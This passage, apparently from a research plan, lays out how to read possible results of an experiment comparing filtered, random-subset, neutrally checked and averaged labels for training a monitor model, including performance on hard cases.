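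If the filtered monitor does no better than the one trained on a random subset, the filter has failed for this task, even if it improved the labels. That would repeat the result from *TrueTeacher*. If the filtered monitor beats the random subset but only matches the neutral check, asking twice helps but the leading premises are unnecessary. Neutral wordings are then the better choice, and they also keep more of the data.

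If filtering improves the average result but worsens results on hard cases, discarding the labels that fail the check would be wrong for a monitor that has to catch those cases. The check could still help decide which replies people should label. If averaged labels do as well as filtered ones, averaging is the better choice because it keeps every reply and takes the same amount of compute.
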